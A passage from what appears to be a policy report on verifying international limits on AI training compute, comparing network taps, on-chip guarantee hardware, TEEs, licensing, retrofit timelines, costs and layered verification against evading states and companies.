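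The links inside a rack are harder to tap because many of them are copper. Optical splitters don't work on copper, so a tap has to decode the signal electronically. This requires either a modified switch chip, which only the switch's manufacturer can supply, or a modified retimer, a component that cleans up a signal and sends it on. Current retimers add about 60 nanoseconds at each hop, which is a significant delay on these links. Cankaya expects both options to be costly and to need at least a year of preparation before manufacturing.

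Some machines leave a much larger gap than one rack. Google's TPU pods can connect more than 9,000 chips before any traffic leaves for another pod, so taps between pods could miss an entire frontier training run. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training keeps it at 40% of that, 9,000 chips would reach the proposed treaty threshold of 10^24 operations in

10^24 ÷ (9,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 2.8 × 10^5 seconds,

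or about three days, compared with the 13 months calculated earlier for a 72-chip rack.

On-chip methods have a clear advantage in this case. A memory monitor or a guarantee processor in the accelerator's package could capture the weights whether or not they left the rack, but a guarantee processor in the network card would miss most of the run. Rubin's rack-scale TEE could attest to the software on all 72 GPUs, as long as the company had not broken the TEE's protection. The memory monitor suits this case best but is among the least developed methods.

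### Exported chips in a third country

If an American company sells 2,000 chips to a cloud provider in Malaysia, network-level verification would need guards, monitored cables and a secure room on the provider's premises. Without a treaty, the provider has little reason to accept these measures, and a smuggler has no reason to accept them.

Attestation and location checks work over the internet, so the exporter could make both a condition of sale. An enclosure whose walls supply the signing key would add evidence that nobody had opened the machine. A guarantee processor with an expiring licence could stop the chips if the buyer no longer responded.

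The exporter would still not know who the provider's customers were. Ansari rates identity checks by cloud providers, like those banks make, as feasible in the near term. But a customer could divide a large job among several providers. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which the 5.8 × 10^23 operations used to train the language model BLOOM are split into 58 jobs of 10^22 each. Guarantee processors that pass on a running count of operations would make such splitting harder to hide, but only if every provider's chips had them.

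### A state that openly leaves

A state that leaves an agreement can unplug the taps. The other parties would find out quickly, because the hashes would stop arriving, but the state's chips would keep working. The same is true of TEEs, memory monitors and tamper-evident enclosures. Cankaya designed the network system for covert adversaries only.

Licensing could at least slow the state down. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which a GPU falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Suppose the state has a million chips and, unrealistically, can use them all for one training run at the speeds assumed above. Performing 10^25 operations would take about 7 hours without restrictions and 29 days at 1% of normal speed. The delay would give other states some time to respond, but a fleet this large is still useful at 1% of its speed, and engineers would meanwhile be trying to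 remove the restriction.

The state may also have unrestricted chips. Ansari cites a model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up chip development in the rival country. Hardware that blocks use is therefore most effective against buyers with no other supplier, and a state considering leaving has a strong reason to find another.

### How long each approach would take

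Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigning accelerators for built-in guarantee hardware would take 1 to 4 years, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance. Ansari reports a CNAS estimate for on-chip mechanisms that also adds development time to the time the chips need to spread.

Retrofits could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting tamper-evident methods to data centres would take 2 to 10 person-years, or about five months to two years for a team of five. Cankaya's design goal is network taps that operators can install in weeks or months.

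| Approach | Arithmetic | If work began in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee hardware built into accelerators | 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years, to 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years | Late 2030 to late 2034 |
| On-chip mechanisms in general | 1.5 + 4 = 5.5 years, to 4 + 4 = 8 years | Mid-2032 to early 2035 |
| Tamper-evident enclosures | 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 years, to 10 ÷ 5 = 2 years | Mid-2027 to early 2029, before outside tests and production |
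| Copper taps inside racks | At least 1 year before manufacturing | 2028 or later |
| Taps on optical links | Weeks or months to install | Depends on when somebody completes a design |

The later dates may be too late, because governments can require new chip features only while a few companies in allied countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari expects this leverage to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

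Recent chip production has weakened some assumptions behind these plans. Nvidia's Rubin has entered production without the guarantee hardware that Petrie and Aarne wanted by 2027, and Epoch AI estimates that about 20.2 million frontier AI chips already exist. Newer chips may make these older ones uncompetitive, but they would still be usable. A secret training run the size of DeepSeek's, with 2,048 chips, would need only about one in 10,000 of them. Even if every new chip had perfect guarantee hardware, the verifier would still have to retrofit the older chips or at least account for them.

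Petrie and Aarne also warn that older chips would stay important for longer if installed computing power grew more slowly. If the total doubled every year, for example, chips that predate a new generation would provide 15% of it 2.7 years after the launch and 7% after 3.9 years. If the total grew by only 50% a year, they would take 4.6 and 6.7 years to fall to the same shares. Adding 1 to 4 years for redesign before the launch would bring the total time in the slower case to between 5.6 and 10.7 years.

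Newer hardware has also made taps less useful, because more of the traffic between accelerators stays on copper. Nvidia's current racks connect 72 GPUs this way, and Cankaya expects groups of 576.

### What a retrofit would cost

Money looks like a smaller obstacle than time. Cankaya estimates that equipment to tap and hash all traffic at the edge of a site with 200,000 GPUs would cost $885,000, even if traffic were 100 times higher than expected. For comparison, Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre at about $9.3 billion. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* estimates that the materials for physical defences against hidden signals would add less than 1% to the cluster's cost.

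| Equipment | Share of the site's cost | For a $9.3 billion site |
|---|---|---|
| Taps at the edge of the site | About 0.01% | $0.9 million |
| Taps on the storage network | 0.3% to 0.5% | $28 million to $47 million |
| Optical taps between groups of accelerators | 0.2% to 1.5% | $19 million to $140 million |
| Enclosures, sensors and jamming | Under 1% | Under $93 million |

All four together would cost at most about 3%, or $280 million. That is within the 5% that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept to satisfy a regulation, but it excludes the guards, the secure environment and any interruption of service. The flexHEG research programme would cost $10 million to $100 million, at most about 1% of the cost of one such site, but that would pay only for development, not for a guarantee processor on every accelerator.

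### How ready the parts are

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as working systems, and "near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear path to being built.

Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of treaty verification. Physical inspection is deployable now, and comprehensive controls on the chip supply chain are near-term. The other four require R&D: counting operations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, flexHEG certificates, and hardware off-switches. A domestic regulator is better placed because it can already use cloud companies' billing records and order those companies to refuse a customer.

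The ratings reflect one author's reading of published work, and at least one reason for them is out of date. Ansari marks TEEs down partly because GPU versions could not cover work on several GPUs, but Nvidia now supports groups of eight. The physical attacks on TEEs would probably still justify a cautious rating. Ansari's list supports the view that on-chip methods will take years. It cannot show that taps that record and hash traffic are closer to readiness, because it includes limits on networking but has no entry for such taps.

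Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about the field as a whole. In July 2025 they judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They reached this view even though they assumed that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make verification much harder.

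### Whether rivals can trust the same chip

Advocates of on-chip methods want evidence from as close to the computation as possible. Baker and colleagues think on-chip security features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. Petrie and Aarne add that a guarantee processor could check a rule without showing an auditor the model, and could bind a developer to a promise about future use, which a network tap cannot do.

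Cankaya, by contrast, recommends that researchers give much lower priority to processors that two rival states could both trust. Researchers have built a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious change to a chip, by altering only the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to find it. *Fingerprinting* cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, who found that no single check on a chip's design or manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A software update also cannot repair a compromised chip once it is in use.

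This is a serious objection to relying on random scans of guarantee processors. A state can gain confidence in a chip for its own use. Cankaya gives the example of a German network card approved for NATO secrets. Its maker configures the chip's circuits in a secure facility after the chip leaves the factory, but this would do little to reassure a rival of NATO.

Petrie and Aarne's partial answer is to compare processors from rival manufacturers. This relies on the same principle as Cankaya's secure environment, so the two proposals are more alike than they first appear. They differ mainly in where they put the redundant hardware. Petrie and Aarne would put it beside each of thousands of accelerators, where it could monitor more. Cankaya would put it at the edge of the site and in one guarded room, where inspectors could watch it more easily.

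Advocates of either approach can also claim that it protects secrets. A guarantee processor reads all the owner's data but gives the verifier only a verdict, whereas the tap system lets the verifier's computers read a small sample. Bandwidth limits expose less than either because, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out, they use only the amount and rate of traffic, not its content.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from having different rules in mind. Cankaya wants to verify bans on particular uses, such as covert influence campaigns run with an approved model. Total operations, or the balance between training and inference, would reveal little about such uses, but taps capture the prompts and answers. To verify a limit on the size of training runs, though, the verifier needs a count of operations, which a guarantee processor is better placed to provide.

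### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They design each layer to check a whole claim on its own, including its accuracy, compliance and completeness. To go undetected, a cheat would have to defeat at least one part of every layer.

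The three layers that rely on people could start first because they need little new technology. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might also reveal an undeclared data centre, which no device in a known building can do. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the three layers are. Whistleblowing, for instance, depends on how many people know of the violation and how loyal they are.

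At the company with 10,000 chips, the verifier might start by counting the chips, sealing the server trays, interviewing staff and tapping the network at the edge of each unit. It could later tap the storage network and send surprise requests to the chips' memory. Cankaya treats these requests as an optional second source of evidence, because taps record data in motion while memory tests check what a machine is holding. As new accelerators arrived, their guarantee processors would cover training inside a rack. Ansari proposes a similar progression for governments, from domestic rules to bilateral agreements and then a multilateral treaty, as happened with nuclear weapons.

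Some layers interfere with each other. If TEEs encrypt the traffic between machines and the keys never leave them, the company may be unable to produce the plaintext that a tap's hashes commit it to. Cankaya expects such encryption to become more common. Nvidia's confidential mode also restricts the performance counters and memory reads that other monitors would use. The parties would therefore have to design the layers together.

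Layers also help less when they depend on the same thing. Suppose each of three layers has a 30% chance of missing a violation. If the layers are independent, all three miss it with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the company has corrupted the guards on whom all three depend. The probability of missing the violation becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 12.4%.

A fourth layer that relied on the same guards would reduce this only to about 10.7%, and adding more such layers could never bring it below 10%.

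| Shared weakness | What it undermines |
|---|---|
| Chips that nobody counted | Every device installed on the known chips |
| Corrupt guards or inspectors | Taps, seals, the secure environment, and protection of TEEs against physical attack |
| Unreliable re-execution | Both taps and memory snapshots |
| A single manufacturer | An Nvidia GPU's TEE and a guarantee processor in an Nvidia network card |
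| Open withdrawal | Every method that only collects evidence |

The parties can reduce some of these weaknesses by drawing inspectors from several countries and buying network cards from a company that doesn't make the GPUs. Finding uncounted chips requires evidence from outside the data centre. One possible source is a registry that tracks each chip from the factory to its destruction, which Ansari rates as feasible in the near term. If a verifier already has several devices inside the building, such a registry would probably help more than another device there.
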